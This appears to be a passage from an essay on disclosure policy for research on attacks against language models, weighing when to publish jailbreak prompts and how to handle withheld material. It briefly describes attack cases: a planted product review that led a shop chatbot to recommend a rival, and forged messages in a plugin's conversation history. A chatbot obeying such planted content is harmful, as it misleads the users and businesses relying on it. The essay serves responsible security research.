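Withholding a prompt from a paper achieves little if the prompt has already circulated on forums for months. But people who know the general idea of an attack don't necessarily have wording that works, so an author can reasonably describe a familiar method and still withhold a new and effective version of it.

The decision about what to publish should depend more on how much harm the material could do than on how new the attack is. The camping shop's developer could publish the review that made the chatbot recommend a rival, because the worst likely result is a lost sale. Working instructions for a weapon should stay out of the paper even if the attack that produced them is old.

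Polyakov and Kuznetsov argue that hiding their method would add little security, since anyone with ordinary access to the model can use it. They confuse being able to use an attack with being able to discover it. Publication does the most to spread attacks that are hard to discover but easy to use. The argument for openness is stronger when an attack is easy to discover, because criminals probably already know about it, or when using it takes so much skill that few readers could repeat it.

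Publishing an attack is usually safer once the vulnerability has been fixed. After a plugin company moves its conversation history to its own server, a forged message no longer works on its plugin, and publishing the text lets other developers test theirs. But the same text may still work on plugins that nobody has repaired. Open-weight models are a harder case, because a developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

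For most jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, the best compromise is to publish the type of attack, the systems tested, the dates, every attempt (including failures) and the judging method, while withholding the exact prompts and any dangerous answers. At least one reviewer outside the research team should check the full record before publication, because the author may later be unwilling or unable to share it, even after promising to. The paper should also give a date for reconsidering the restrictions. Otherwise, material withheld only until the provider fixed a flaw may stay private long afterwards.
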